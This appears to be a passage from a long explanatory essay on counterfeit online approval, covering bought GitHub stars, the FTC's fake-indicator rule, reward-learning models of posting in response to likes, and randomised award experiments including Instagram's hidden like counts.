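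The 32 per cent figure cannot safely be applied to purchased followers. The experiment's readers could see the whole comment and judge it in a few seconds, whereas someone looking at a stranger's profile has much less to go on, so the count might matter more. But adding another thousand followers to a count already in the thousands may have little effect. The experiment planted only one vote on each comment, so it provides little evidence of what a second or ten-thousandth would do.

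The result also does not show how many readers came to think better of the comment. A reader may have read it more generously because someone else seemed to have liked it, so that his vote expressed real esteem even though a fake vote had prompted it. Or he may have copied the other votes without changing his opinion of the comment.

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts studied false popularity by inverting the song rankings in an artificial music market. According to *The difference between a herd and a crowd*, a blog essay that cites their 2008 paper, they judged a song's quality by how well it did when listeners chose independently of one another. By that standard, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other outcome was possible. A musician with a middling song therefore seems to have the most to gain from false popularity, because its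 success depends heavily on what listeners believe other people like.

### Six million suspected stars

GitHub's public record of who starred what and when is unusually open, so researchers can look for bought stars on a large scale. Using their program StarScout, He and colleagues searched the record from July 2019 to December 2024, which contains 326 million stars.

#### How to spot a bought star

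StarScout searches for accounts that gave one star, did at most one other thing in the same project on the same day, and then became inactive. A newcomer who lost interest in GitHub would show the same pattern, so the researchers counted these stars only when a project had at least 50 suspect ones. They chose that threshold because merchants often sell at least 50 stars at a time.

More careful merchants use the same accounts repeatedly, which gives them longer histories. But the merchant has promised delivery by a certain date, so the accounts keep arriving together. StarScout looks for groups that meet this condition:

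at least 50 accounts and 10 projects, with each project receiving stars from at least 25 of the accounts within some 30-day period

A few dozen friends might all star the same project in one month after hearing about it at a conference, but they are unlikely to do that for ten projects.

The program flagged about 6 million stars, 4.93 million of them through this group pattern. Some projects that received them had not paid for them. Many well-known projects had a few, and the researchers infer that fake accounts star famous projects to look normal.

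To find probable buyers, the researchers kept only projects with a sudden spike in suspected fake stars. In at least one month, a project had to receive more than 50 of them, and they had to make up over half of that month's stars. Suspected fakes also had to exceed 10 per cent of the project's total stars. That left 18,617 projects with 3.81 million suspected fake stars.

These remain suspicions, since the researchers could not ask the account owners or see where they had logged in. To check the method, they ran it on a malware campaign that others had already exposed, and it found 81 per cent of the projects and 76 per cent of the accounts. They also found that 90 per cent of the projects that had probably bought stars had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. This fits with GitHub removing fraudulent projects, although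 projects can disappear for other reasons. Even if the method were right 99 times in 100, it would still wrongly flag about 180 projects.

#### What the stars were for

The practice grew quickly in 2024. In July, 3,499 projects had suspected campaigns, nearly 17 per cent of all projects that received 50 or more stars that month.

Most of these buyers probably wanted stars to make strangers feel safe enough to run their programs, rather than to win admiration. The deleted projects often had names that advertised pirated software, cheats for computer games or automatic cryptocurrency trading, and the researchers think most of these projects were traps. One project they examined had 111 stars, at least 109 of them apparently fake. It posed as a blockchain application, but it would have stolen the cryptocurrency of anyone who ran it.

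Other buyers had more ordinary aims. Many of the surviving projects that the researchers examined involved artificial intelligence or blockchains, crowded fields in which projects compete for attention. Some investors consult star counts when judging a young company, and some programmers want an impressive profile for job applications.

#### What happened to real attention

He and colleagues then asked whether bought stars brought in genuine ones. They followed projects month by month and estimated how each month's real stars varied with the real and fake stars of earlier months. Their model compares each project with itself over time, so lasting differences between projects, such as a famous author, should not distort the result. For the following month it gives approximately:

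% change in real stars ≈ 0.36 × (% change in earlier real stars) + 0.07 × (% change in earlier fake stars)

If a project that normally gains 200 real stars a month gets 10 per cent more real stars than usual this month, the model predicts about 7 extra real stars next month. If it gets 10 per cent more fake stars instead, the model predicts between one and two extra real stars. The effect of the fake stars falls by more than half in the second month and is negative after that. In each later month, a 10 per cent rise in fake stars is associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer real stars, or a little under one star for this project. Taken at face value, these losses would cancel the early gain after about three more months.

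The researchers suggest that the star count attracts visitors, who then find little activity in the project. But they warn that the figures do not prove cause and effect. An inexperienced developer might both buy stars and neglect the project, and the neglect could explain the later decline. A developer might also buy stars for a launch that would have attracted a brief burst of interest anyway.

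Undetected fakes could also explain the early gain. StarScout misses some fake stars, and the model counts those as real. If a merchant delivered an order over several weeks and StarScout missed some of the later stars, they would look like real stars that the earlier ones had attracted.

The planted-vote experiment is better evidence than the GitHub figures that counterfeit approval can produce real approval, because the votes were assigned at random. The GitHub figures are closer to what buyers actually do, and they suggest that the benefit is small and short-lived when people can examine the product. That may be enough for a buyer who only needs to impress an investor next week or deceive a victim today.

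### The US rule on fake indicators

The FTC had sued Devumi under a general ban on deceptive practices. The Supreme Court later ruled that the provision the agency had used did not allow it to recover money, which made a repeat of the Devumi judgment difficult. The FTC (2024) then issued a rule on fake reviews and testimonials, which took effect on 21 October 2024 and covers social media in 16 CFR 465.8. The rule lets the agency seek civil penalties. *What the FTC's final rule means for fake indicators of social media* (2024), a guide by the law firm BCLP, gives the maximum as $51,744 per violation.

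The section covers any measure the public uses to judge someone's social media influence, including followers, views, likes and comments. Such a measure is fake if it comes from a bot, an invented person, a copied identity or a hijacked account, or if it otherwise does "not reflect a real individual's or entity's activities, opinions, findings, or experiences".

This wording covers paid human clickers less clearly than bots. A woman who likes a hundred photographs for a fee has no opinion of any of them, but the likes do reflect her own activity. New York's earlier definition would clearly have covered her because it required genuine interest. During the drafting, a trade association asked the FTC whether "fake" meant only bots and false accounts, and the final wording still seems to leave a defendant some room to argue that paid human likes are not fake.

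The rule applies only to a person who knew, or should have known, that the indicators were fake. An influencer who orders 50,000 followers overnight for a few hundred dollars would struggle to claim she didn't know. BCLP notes that the FTC did not intend to make firms that hire her in good faith liable for her followers. The agency also declined to cover hidden measures that affect only a platform's algorithms, so the rule covers only figures that people can see.

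Finally, the federal rule requires that the fakes serve to misrepresent someone's influence or importance "for a commercial purpose", as when a consultant buys followers to win clients. A student who buys 500 likes for her holiday photographs only to feel popular has probably broken the platform's rules, but she does not appear to have broken the federal one. The company that sold her the likes may still be liable, because the ban on selling covers fakes that *can* be used for commercial deception, and another customer could have used the same likes to sell sunglasses.

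## Like counts as a reward: posting records and brain scans

A student who buys likes only to feel popular must get something from the number itself. Many people think the same of anyone who posts online. They compare social media to a Skinner box, a cage in which a rat presses a lever for food, with posting as the lever press and likes as the food.

A rat presses a lever faster when pressing it has recently produced more food. If likes reward people in the same way, someone whose recent posts got many likes should post again sooner. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, looked for this pattern in more than a million posts by about 4,000 people.

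### The cost of posting and the cost of waiting

The researchers adapted a theory that Yael Niv and colleagues published in 2007 to explain how fast laboratory animals respond. An animal that can press a lever for food at any time has to balance the effort of pressing quickly against the food it misses by waiting. A woman who posts photographs faces a similar tradeoff. She can post three times in a day, but then she has to take and upload three pictures in a hurry, or she can wait a week and get no new likes in the meantime.

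In the model of Lindström and colleagues, each post brings her:

net reward = likes − C/τ − R̄ × τ

Here τ (tau) is the number of days since her last post, C is how much she minds the effort, and R̄ is the average rate at which she has been getting likes. As τ grows, the penalty for effort, C/τ, shrinks and the penalty for waiting, R̄τ, grows. (Strictly, R̄ is an average of likes minus these penalties.)

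If you multiply the two costs together, τ cancels out and leaves C × R̄, however long she waits. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best wait is the one that makes C/τ equal to R̄τ:

best τ = √(C / R̄)

Suppose C is 100 and she has been earning 25 likes a day. Her best wait is 2 days, when the penalties for effort and waiting are each equivalent to 50 likes, or 100 in total. The total would be 125 if she posted after one day (100 + 25) or after four days (25 + 100). If her rate rises to 100 likes a day, her best wait falls to 1 day, so quadrupling the rate halves the wait.

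The square-root rule follows from the researchers' equation, but their simulated user does not calculate it. She finds a good wait by trial and error:

change in planned wait = learning rate × (this wait − last wait) × net reward

Suppose she waits a day longer than last time and the likes fall 10 short of covering her costs. The last two terms are 1 and −10. With a learning rate of 0.001, the change is −0.01. Because the model keeps the planned wait on a logarithmic scale, her next planned wait will be about 1 per cent shorter. If the likes had exceeded her costs by 10, she would have learned to wait slightly longer. Her actual waits vary randomly around the planned one, so she has different waits to compare.

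### A million posts

The largest set of records covered 851,946 Instagram posts by 2,039 people who had entered a photography contest there. Lindström and colleagues fitted their reward model to each person's record and compared it with a simpler model in which the person posts at a constant average rate and ignores likes. They scored the two models on how closely each fitted the record, with a penalty for extra parameters. The reward model did better for about 70 per cent of the users.

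They then used the model to estimate R̄ for each user at each moment. When R̄ was high, the user's next post came about 18 per cent sooner than when it was low, a difference of roughly eight hours.

Some Instagram users post for money, and some of their likes may be fake, so the researchers repeated the analysis on picture threads in three discussion forums, where members had less to gain financially. The 2,127 users had posted 190,721 times. When R̄ was high, waits were 8 per cent shorter in the men's fashion forum, 16 per cent shorter in the women's fashion forum and 18 per cent shorter in the gardening forum.

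Under the square-root rule, a 1 per cent rise in R̄ should shorten these users' wait by about 0.5 per cent, but the actual figure was 0.34 per cent on Instagram and between 0.18 and 0.41 per cent on the forums. The response may be weaker because people are slow to learn the best wait, or because they post partly for reasons unrelated to likes.

Some users hardly responded to likes. When the researchers sorted users into four groups by their learning rates and other parameters, one group had such low learning rates that the constant-rate model described it much better. Instagram users with many followers also seemed to get less out of each additional like. If that is right, buying likes should please people with few followers more than people with many.

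### The gardener who never looks

Likes and posting speed rise and fall together in the records, but this could happen even if likes had no effect on anyone. A member of the gardening forum might post every four days in winter and every two days in summer, when more is in flower. Her winter pictures might get 10 likes each and her summer ones 40, because people prefer pictures of roses to pictures of bare soil. Even if she never looked at the count, a model in which likes speed up posting would fit her record better than one with a constant posting rate.

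Lindström and colleagues tried several other models, including one that left out effort and one from the theory of how animals forage. All fitted worse than their own, but none modelled the seasons, so this doesn't rule out the gardener. When they compared high and low R̄, they allowed for the weekday and for how many times the person had posted before, but neither would fully remove a seasonal pattern.

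The model estimates R̄ from the user's past waits as well as her past likes, because both costs depend on τ. Someone who posts in fast and slow spells for her own reasons could therefore show a link between R̄ and her next wait even if likes didn't influence her.

A separate analysis avoids this problem by using the likes themselves. On all four sites, the researchers found that past likes improved a forecast of the next wait beyond what past waits alone provided. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but the name is misleading because one thing can help forecast another without causing it, as a falling barometer does with rain.

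Cause and effect may also run the other way, with faster posting bringing more likes. Anderson and Wood (2023) reanalysed Instagram data from the same source in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, and point out that the records do not show when each like arrived. Some of a photograph's likes may have come after the next post, because a new post can bring visitors to the profile who also like the previous picture. Posting quickly would then have raised the earlier picture's count. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) add, in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, that a platform's algorithm may show frequent posters to more people, which would also earn them more likes.

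Someone who spends more time on a site during a slow month at work may like more of other people's pictures, get more likes in return, and post more. In that case, her free time would explain both the likes and the posts.

### Likes from invented users

In *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?*, Lindström and colleagues explain that they ran an experiment because it is hard to establish causes by observation. They recruited 176 people online to spend 25 minutes on an imitation social network, where participants could post memes (joke pictures with captions) whenever they liked. On average, each person posted about once every two minutes.

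The likes appeared to come from other people on the site, but the researchers chose the numbers at random. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, and the order varied from person to person. Lindström and colleagues found that people waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent.

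These likes were counterfeit, since nobody had judged the memes, but they still changed what people did. Because the researchers set the number of likes, neither the seasons nor a burst of free time could explain the result. This small experiment is stronger evidence that counterfeit approval can influence its recipient than the million posts are.

But it doesn't show why the likes worked. A participant who gets 15 likes may enjoy them, or he may post more only because he thinks the group wants more memes. Someone who sells sunglasses on Instagram would also post more when likes rose, hoping for more sales, even if the number gave her no pleasure. The participants also spent less than half an hour posting other people's jokes to strangers. Experiments that give out likes at random or hide the count on a real platform come closer to ordinary use.

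### Likes in the brain scanner

If likes are rewarding in themselves, the brain might respond to them as it does to food or money. For *The Power of the Like in Adolescence* (2016), Sherman, Payton and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 teenagers as they looked at photographs on an imitation of Instagram. The teenagers had submitted some of the photographs themselves. Each photograph appeared with a number of likes, supposedly from other young people in the study, but the experimenters had made the numbers up.

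Photographs with many likes produced more activity than those with few in several brain regions, including some that other studies have linked to reward, attention and thinking about other people. When the photograph was the teenager's own, these regions included the nucleus accumbens, part of a deep brain structure called the striatum that responds to food and money. The teenagers had no reason to doubt the like counts, so the brain's response evidently did not depend on whether anyone had actually given the likes.

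Activity in the striatum does not by itself show that the likes were rewarding, because the striatum is active at many other times, such as when something surprising happens or a person begins a movement. Anderson and Wood cite a review of scanning studies in which activity in the putamen, another part of the striatum, grew as people practised a task. The expectation of reward does not directly affect the putamen, so a habit could activate it without any reward.

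As with the teacher's "Excellent", the strength of the evidence depends on a ratio. If, to use invented figures, the striatum responds in 80 per cent of situations people find rewarding and 40 per cent of those they don't, its activity only doubles the odds that likes are rewarding. This is much weaker evidence than a picture of a glowing brain suggests. It would be more convincing if the teenagers whose striatum responded most to a well-liked photograph later posted more photographs like it.

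Niv's theory proposes that the background level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, represents the average rate of reward. Lindström and colleagues mention an experiment in which a drug that raised dopamine made people respond faster, as the theory predicts, but they acknowledge that posting times can't show what happens in the brain.

da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, took a different approach and measured the size of brain regions. They scanned 96 people aged 18 to 24 and used the participants' Instagram histories, which went back nearly six years on average, to estimate how strongly each one responded to likes. The volumes of several regions helped to predict this, including the putamen and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

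The size of a brain region doesn't show what it does when a like arrives. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, since they searched 83 regions in fewer than a hundred people and had not predicted which specific ones would matter. Amygdala volume also helped predict social anxiety and problematic social media use, so it may reflect a more general sensitivity.

### Posting out of habit

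With enough practice, rats keep pressing a lever for food even when they no longer want the food, because the sight of the lever is enough to trigger the habit. If likes work the same way, they might matter least to the people who post most. Anderson and Wood suspected that heavy users of social media also act out of habit, and that a phone in the hand or a dull moment on the sofa might prompt them to post, however many likes their last post got.

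They first looked at 1.43 million posts by 1,836 Instagram users. To exclude professionally run accounts and people who had bought likes, they left out anyone who averaged more than 1,000 likes per post. Likes shortened the wait before the next post mainly among people who posted rarely. The difference was minute, though. The variation in waiting times that it explained was about half a per cent of the variation the model left unexplained. They measured habit by how often a person posted, which is nearly the same thing as the waiting time they wanted to predict.

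Their second study solved this problem and supplied the missing arrival times. For a week they followed 121 Facebook users, who made 1,907 posts. Research assistants checked the accounts about every 15 minutes between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. and recorded each new reaction. Beforehand, the participants had filled in a questionnaire about habit, which asked, for example, whether they posted "without thinking".

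People with weak habits, typical of someone who posted twice a week, waited about 29 per cent less time before posting again when they got seven or eight more positive reactions than usual. Among people with strong habits, typical of daily posters, the researchers detected no effect. The difference between the groups was again statistically small, though larger than on Instagram. When the researchers measured habit by past posting instead, the pattern was similar, but the effect on infrequent posters was not quite statistically significant.

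A week is a short time, and the average post received only about three positive reactions. People who already post every day also have less room to post more often, so they might look insensitive to likes even if they care about them. Participants also knew that someone was watching, because they had to add the observers' profile as a friend.

But the people with strong habits said they cared about feedback at least as much as others did. They also predicted that good feedback would make them post more, and it did not. So a like may still please someone after it has stopped affecting how often he posts, even though his posting record would suggest that likes no longer reward him.

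Turner and colleagues, a team led from Cambridge, built habit into the model itself. In simplified form, their user plans as follows:

planned wait = w × (recent average wait) + (1 − w) × (wait that recent likes suggest)

The habit weight, w, lies between 0 and 1. If she has been posting every two days, recent likes suggest a wait of one day, and w is 0.7, she plans to wait 1.7 days. At w = 1 she would ignore likes.

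The team compared seven models on the records of 2,696 Twitter users. They developed their methods on 1,138 of them, published a plan for the analysis, and then repeated it on the other 1,558. A model combining reward and habit fitted best in both groups, and also fitted better than the model of Lindström and colleagues. One rival model allowed posting to speed up or slow down over time without specifying a cause, which made it a harder test than a model with a constant posting rate.

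Turner and colleagues also found that people posted slightly sooner after getting more likes than they had come to expect. The coefficient was −0.031, where a negative number means a shorter wait before the next post. Simulated users who followed the mixed models, which fitted best overall, gave only −0.011 or −0.016, about a third to a half of the observed effect. Simulated users governed entirely by reward gave −0.04 or −0.05. The researchers conclude that their model probably underestimates how much people learn from likes.

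The effect may have been small partly because half the users averaged only about one like per post, which left little to learn from. The model also treats the number of likes a post gets as independent of how long the user has waited, which the team considers unlikely. The users were volunteers who had taken surveys on a website about happiness and supplied their Twitter names, so they may not be typical.

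The results partly support Anderson and Wood on habit. Frequent posters had higher habit weights. If their habits had made them insensitive to likes, one might also expect them to learn from likes more slowly, but there was no clear evidence of this. Perhaps they keep track of their likes as well as anyone else but act on them less.

### Adolescents and adults

Parents often worry that likes affect teenagers more than adults. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues applied Lindström's model to 7,718 Instagram users with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and 8,895 with estimated ages of 30 to 39. Together, these users had posted about 1.7 million times. The adolescents' average learning rate was 0.0009 and the adults' was 0.0006, a difference the researchers give as 44 per cent.

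The difference is small compared with the variation within each age group, so adolescents' and adults' learning rates overlap almost completely. The standardised difference was 0.08. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher learning rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the two groups did not differ.

The estimates for individuals were also poor. When the researchers tested the method on simulated users with known learning rates, the correlation between the true and estimated rates was only 0.18. A doctor could not use such an estimate to decide whether a particular teenager was too dependent on likes. Group averages were more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out, and the method did detect a difference between two simulated groups.

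The two age groups also differed in other ways. Adolescents received about 207 likes per post and adults 97, and adolescents waited nearly a day longer between posts. The researchers suggest that a teenager's followers may also be more representative of the people she knows offline. An adult whose friends mostly aren't on Instagram might care less about likes there but be just as sensitive to approval.

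Turner and colleagues likewise found that older Twitter users relied more on habit, but age accounted for well under 1 per cent of the variation in habit weights. Men appeared to rely on habit slightly more than women, but the evidence was borderline.

da Silva Pinho and colleagues then gave 92 adolescents and 102 adults the same imitation network, which removed the difference in audience. Participants chose memes to post and saw how many likes each had received. For the first seven minutes the memes on offer had between 28 and 34 likes, and for the next seven between 6 and 18. Forty people had rated the memes beforehand, and the participants knew this. The likes were therefore genuine judgments of the memes, but nobody had judged the participants or even known that they would post.

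When the likes fell, the adolescents' mood dropped by about 6 points on a scale of 1 to 100, and the adults' by about 3. Approval of somebody else's joke seems to have been enough to affect how people felt. But the popular memes came first for everyone, so some of the drop may have come from boredom after 15 minutes of memes, and teenagers may get bored more easily.

The researchers had expected the adolescents to post less when the likes fell, but they report no such difference in posting speed. (The test they give is whether the change differed between the age groups.) This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier meme experiment, in which fewer likes did slow people down. This may be because these participants knew the ratings were old, so a low count gave them no reason to think anyone was tired of their posts.

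### Depression

People with depression usually respond less than others to rewards such as small sums of money in laboratory tasks, but they may respond more than others to rewards on social media. Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 7,736 Twitter users and more than 17 million posts in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*. Niv, whose theory underlies Lindström's model, co-wrote the paper.

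They used a simpler test than the full model, checking for each user whether a higher average number of likes per post on one day went with more posts the next day. They did not know exactly when the likes arrived, so they counted them on the day of the post. This matters less on Twitter than it might elsewhere, because earlier research suggests that half of a tweet's engagement comes within about 80 minutes.

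The team had three samples. The first contained 1,045 people who had said on Twitter that they had been diagnosed with depression, and 5,001 randomly chosen users. The second contained 601 people who had answered one question about how often they had recently felt depressed. The third contained 1,089 people who had completed a full depression questionnaire, and the researchers published their plan for this analysis in advance.

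In each sample, the link between likes and later posting was stronger, or at least less negative, in more depressed people, but the differences were very small. In the first sample, one standard deviation more likes went with about 0.03 standard deviations more posts the next day, and the link was stronger by 0.013 among people with depression. The differences in the other two samples were 0.026 and 0.008.

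The result also depended on how the researchers measured depression. In the second sample, it appeared when they split people into high and low depression groups, but not when they used the full five-point scale. In the third, it was no longer significant when they used a doctor's diagnosis instead of the questionnaire. They found no consistent result for retweets, which pass a post on to other people. They suggest that a like expresses praise more directly, but acknowledge that the retweet data may have been too weak to show an effect.

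If the link is real, it could have several causes. People with depression may get less approval offline and look for it on Twitter, or people whose posting depends heavily on likes may become depressed when the likes stop. The team measured depression only once, so they cannot tell which came first. Turner and colleagues found no relation between wellbeing and learning from likes, but their questionnaire measured happiness, which is only moderately related to the absence of negative feelings.

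The third sample is also a problem for the comparison with a Skinner box, because its members on average posted slightly less on the day after their posts had done well. The coefficient was −0.017, and each standard deviation of depression raised it by 0.008, so it would still be about −0.009 for someone one standard deviation above the average. In this sample, being "more reinforced by likes" mostly meant a smaller drop in posting after getting them.

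Mirea and colleagues think the reason may be that likes encouraged posting more in people who usually received many of them than in those who received few. This could be true even if each like matters less to people who already have a large following, as Lindström and colleagues found on Instagram. Someone who usually gets 50 likes will probably notice getting 100, but someone who usually gets one may not notice getting two.

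## Experiments that give likes at random or hide the count

To rule out explanations such as the gardener's seasons, a researcher can give approval at random, as the planted-vote experiment did. Suppose he tosses a coin for each of 200 gardeners and arranges extra likes for those who get heads. The two groups should then have similar numbers of rose growers and of people about to lose interest in the forum, so if the gardeners with extra likes go on to post more, the likes are probably why. Chance can still put a few more keen gardeners in one group, but a statistician can calculate how big a difference that is likely to make.

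Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, point out that interviews can't replace experiments, because people may misjudge how praise affects them. Anderson and Wood's habitual posters made this mistake.

Likes given at random are counterfeit approval, because worse work would have earned just as many. The recipients don't know the likes are random and assume that somebody liked their work, so these experiments show how people respond to counterfeit approval that they believe is real.

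### Barnstars on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors sometimes thank one another with a barnstar, an award that appears on the recipient's user page. It is free to give and comes with no money.

Restivo and van de Rijt listed the 144,120 people who had edited the English Wikipedia in the previous 30 days and kept the most productive 1 per cent, about 1,440 editors. They left out anyone who already had a barnstar or held special administrative powers. They picked 200 of the rest at random, gave barnstars to 100, and watched all 200 for 90 days.

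Only very active editors could enter this lottery, so the award depended partly on their work. But the 100 who got a barnstar were picked at random from a group of 200, so the award didn't show that anyone preferred their edits.

The researchers report that a barnstar raised median output by 60 per cent. They compared each editor's running total of article edits with his total for the 30 days before the experiment. By the end, the median ratio was 2.94 for recipients and 2.21 for the others. These figures differ by only 33 per cent, and the reported 60 per cent appears only if the running totals include the month before the award:

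(2.94 − 1) / (2.21 − 1) = 1.94 / 1.21 ≈ 1.60

On that reading, an editor who had made 100 edits in the month before would typically make 194 in the next three months with a barnstar and 121 without one. At his old pace he would have made 300. Both groups slowed down, probably because some of the busiest editors had been in an unusually busy spell, but the barnstar made the decline smaller.

The gap lasted all 90 days. If barnstars had no effect, a difference this large would appear in only about one such experiment in a thousand. Five recipients stopped editing altogether, compared with 14 of the others, so part of the gain may have come from keeping people who would otherwise have left.

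Other editors later gave more barnstars to 12 of the recipients, but to only two people in the comparison group. The 12 had not been more productive than the other recipients before these later awards, so Restivo and van de Rijt think the first barnstar had raised their standing. The counterfeit award seems to have led to genuine ones, although 12 people in 100 are too few to explain much of the rise in the median.

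Because a barnstar is public, recipients may have worked harder to live up to it in front of other editors. The experiment cannot separate that motive from the pleasure of feeling appreciated.

### Early success on other sites

van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave random people a head start on four sites, including the fundraising site Kickstarter and the petition site Change.org. They measured how much support other people then added. Like the planted votes, their results are mainly about onlookers and say little about whether the recipient tried harder.

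Of the petitions that started with a dozen planted signatures, 66 per cent attracted at least one more, compared with 52 per cent of those that got no help. More help did not bring proportionally more success, and on Kickstarter, for example, doubling the money did not double the effect.

The petition experiment used 200 petitions and found that planted signatures had no significant effect on the overall rate of signing. In 2016 van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues posted 400 petitions that differed only in tightly controlled ways, and varied the number of planted signatures more widely. This time, the more signatures they planted, the more people signed, but the effect was small.

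### More posts of the same kind

Members of the discussion site Reddit could buy one another an award called Gold. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, Burtch and colleagues (2022) gave it anonymously to randomly chosen posts by 905 users over two months. They bought the awards themselves, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019).

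The recipients then posted more often and at greater length, and the effect was strongest among newer members. But when researchers later gave awards to Wikipedia editors at various levels of activity, only the highly productive ones did more work. Perhaps a newcomer to Reddit is unsure whether anyone wants to read him, so he learns a good deal from an award, while an occasional Wikipedia editor has little time to spare.

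The recipients' new posts also resembled their own earlier posts more closely, which Burtch and colleagues describe as more exploitation and less exploration. A diner exploits when she orders a dish she knows she likes, and explores when she tries another. Reward learning predicts this. But a lottery had chosen the posts, so a dull joke was as likely to win Gold as a brilliant one, and its author had just as much reason to write another like it.

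Neither experiment shows that approval made anyone's work better. Restivo and van de Rijt counted edits, so a careless edit counted as much as a good one. Hergueux, Algan and colleagues (2024) studied Wikipedia editors over nine years and found that those who cared more about their social image contributed lower-quality content on average. This correlation doesn't prove that awards lower quality, but if they did, a count of edits would not show it.

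### A quarter more likes on Facebook

A platform can raise someone's likes without faking any by showing their posts to more people. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) describes an experiment of this kind on Facebook's News Feed. The team randomly picked 2 per cent of the people who produce posts and gave their posts wider distribution among their followers. They received 26 per cent more likes and 9 per cent more comments than another random 2 per cent, and posted 0.19 per cent more.

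At that rate, someone who posts ten times a week would add about one post a year.

The extra likes were genuine, since they came from followers who had seen the posts. A producer might still take them to mean that her posts had improved, when only her audience had grown.

Earlier results would have suggested a much larger response. In the Instagram records, a 1 per cent rise in the average rate of reward went with a wait about 0.34 per cent shorter. In the 25-minute meme experiment, people waited 10.9 per cent longer when their likes fell by about two-thirds, which works out at roughly 0.09 per cent for each 1 per cent. If Facebook's producers had been equally sensitive, 26 per cent more likes would have multiplied their posting by:

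- 1.26^0.34 ≈ 1.08, or 8 per cent more posts, going by the Instagram records
- 1.26^0.09 ≈ 1.02, or 2 per cent more posts, going by the meme experiment

The actual increase was about a tenth of the smaller prediction. Some producers were professionals, who may post on a schedule however many likes they get. Others may not have noticed the change. Someone whose posts usually get between 20 and 80 likes could easily miss a rise in the average from 50 to 63.

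*Feedback Shaping* (2021), a paper about the professional network LinkedIn, discusses a further difficulty with experiments on feeds. In an ordinary randomised experiment, researchers assume that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. But readers have limited time, so a platform that gives one creator more attention may take it from another. If the creators who lose attention are in the comparison group, the treatment looks more effective than it is. This probably mattered little at Facebook, where the experiment favoured only 2 per cent of producers and took attention mostly from people outside both groups.

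Both companies wanted to learn how to direct attention so that people would create more. For example, a platform might notify a creator's audience when she posts again after a long absence. Any likes that follow are sincere, but the platform sent the notification to encourage her to keep posting.

### Instagram's hidden counts

The award experiments measured only what people did, so they don't show whether likes change how people feel. Instagram and Facebook measured both behaviour and feelings when they tried hiding like counts.

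Facebook had some reason to expect that hiding the counts would make people feel better. In *Social Comparison and Facebook*, the company's researchers matched a survey of 38,000 people in 18 countries with each person's activity over the previous month. People who often compared themselves with others saw more feedback on their friends' posts, and the researchers suggested hiding the counts as one remedy. But these people also spent more time on Facebook and had more friends there, so the counts may not have caused the comparisons.

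Instagram began its test in Canada in May 2019 and, according to Fortune (2019), later extended it to six other countries. The company called the work Project Daisy. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard working paper, prints many of the results from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, made public in 2021.

Users in the Daisy test could no longer see how many likes other people's posts had received, but they could still see the totals for their own. One participant was pleased with the change, saying "I'll be the only one that will notice if it flopped".

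#### What people did

When the counts were hidden, Instagram users gave 1.2 per cent fewer likes (±0.3 percentage points) and 2.1 per cent fewer comments (±0.7). Perhaps a high count encourages people to add to it, as a planted vote does. It also helps them choose what to look at. Another participant said he would scroll past a meme but might read it if it had a hundred thousand likes.

The number of people who posted on a given day hardly changed (an estimated fall of 0.01 per cent, with a margin of 0.33 points). The company measured the number of posts much less precisely. Teenagers created an estimated 14 per cent more posts for the main feed, but the margin was 29 points, so the true change could have been a substantial fall.

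The number of people posting stayed steady when like counts were hidden, which is some evidence against the idea that people post mainly to show others how popular they are. It fits better with the view that approval is rewarding in itself. But the number could also have stayed steady because some people stopped posting when they could no longer show off, while about as many others started because a flop would no longer be public.

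Facebook tested hiding like counts only in Australia, where posting fell by 1.1 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.75 percentage points. Most of the fall came from people sharing fewer of other people's posts. Original posts fell by an estimated 0.4 per cent, which is well within the margin of error.

Instagram also asked how often people had liked a post they didn't enjoy, for example to support the poster or out of social obligation. Younger users who could still see the counts averaged 3.3, apparently on a five-point scale, so counterfeit likes between friends seem to be common. The average was only 0.08 lower among those with hidden counts, and the company reported no effect size for the difference. People who like a friend's post out of obligation have little reason to stop when the friend can still see who liked it.

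#### How they felt

About 5,500 younger Instagram users answered a survey in the seventh week of the test. Like counts were hidden for roughly half of them. They rated how good they had felt when looking at their feed that week. The average rating was 3.51 with hidden counts and 3.52 with visible ones.

Users with hidden counts did compare their likes with other people's less often. They averaged 2.44 on the scale, against 2.64 for the others, a difference equivalent to one user in five moving down a single step. They also cared slightly less about how many likes they got. The company reports both effects as a correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so hiding the counts explains about half a per cent of the variation between users on each measure.

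The survey was large enough to detect correlations as small as 0.03, so any effect on average mood was probably smaller than that. Older users felt slightly worse in the third week, but the difference had faded by the seventh.

*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* nevertheless states in its summary that Daisy had positive effects on teenagers' well-being. That claim seems to rest on a different question, about whether hiding other people's counts would make Instagram better or worse for the user personally. Younger users who had tried it rated it 3.30 on average, against 3.12 among those who hadn't. They approved of the change but did not report feeling better. On Facebook, young people who had tried it rated it lower for themselves than the comparison group did (2.94 against 3.20), although they worried a little less about being judged.

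In 2020, employees showed Mark Zuckerberg a slide on which they had written "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures", according to press coverage quoted by Screenagers, a website about young people and screens. But teenagers in focus groups had told the company that like counts made them anxious. These findings could both be true if hiding the counts relieved a few anxious users and slightly annoyed many others, or if the anxious users cared most about their own totals, which Daisy still showed them.

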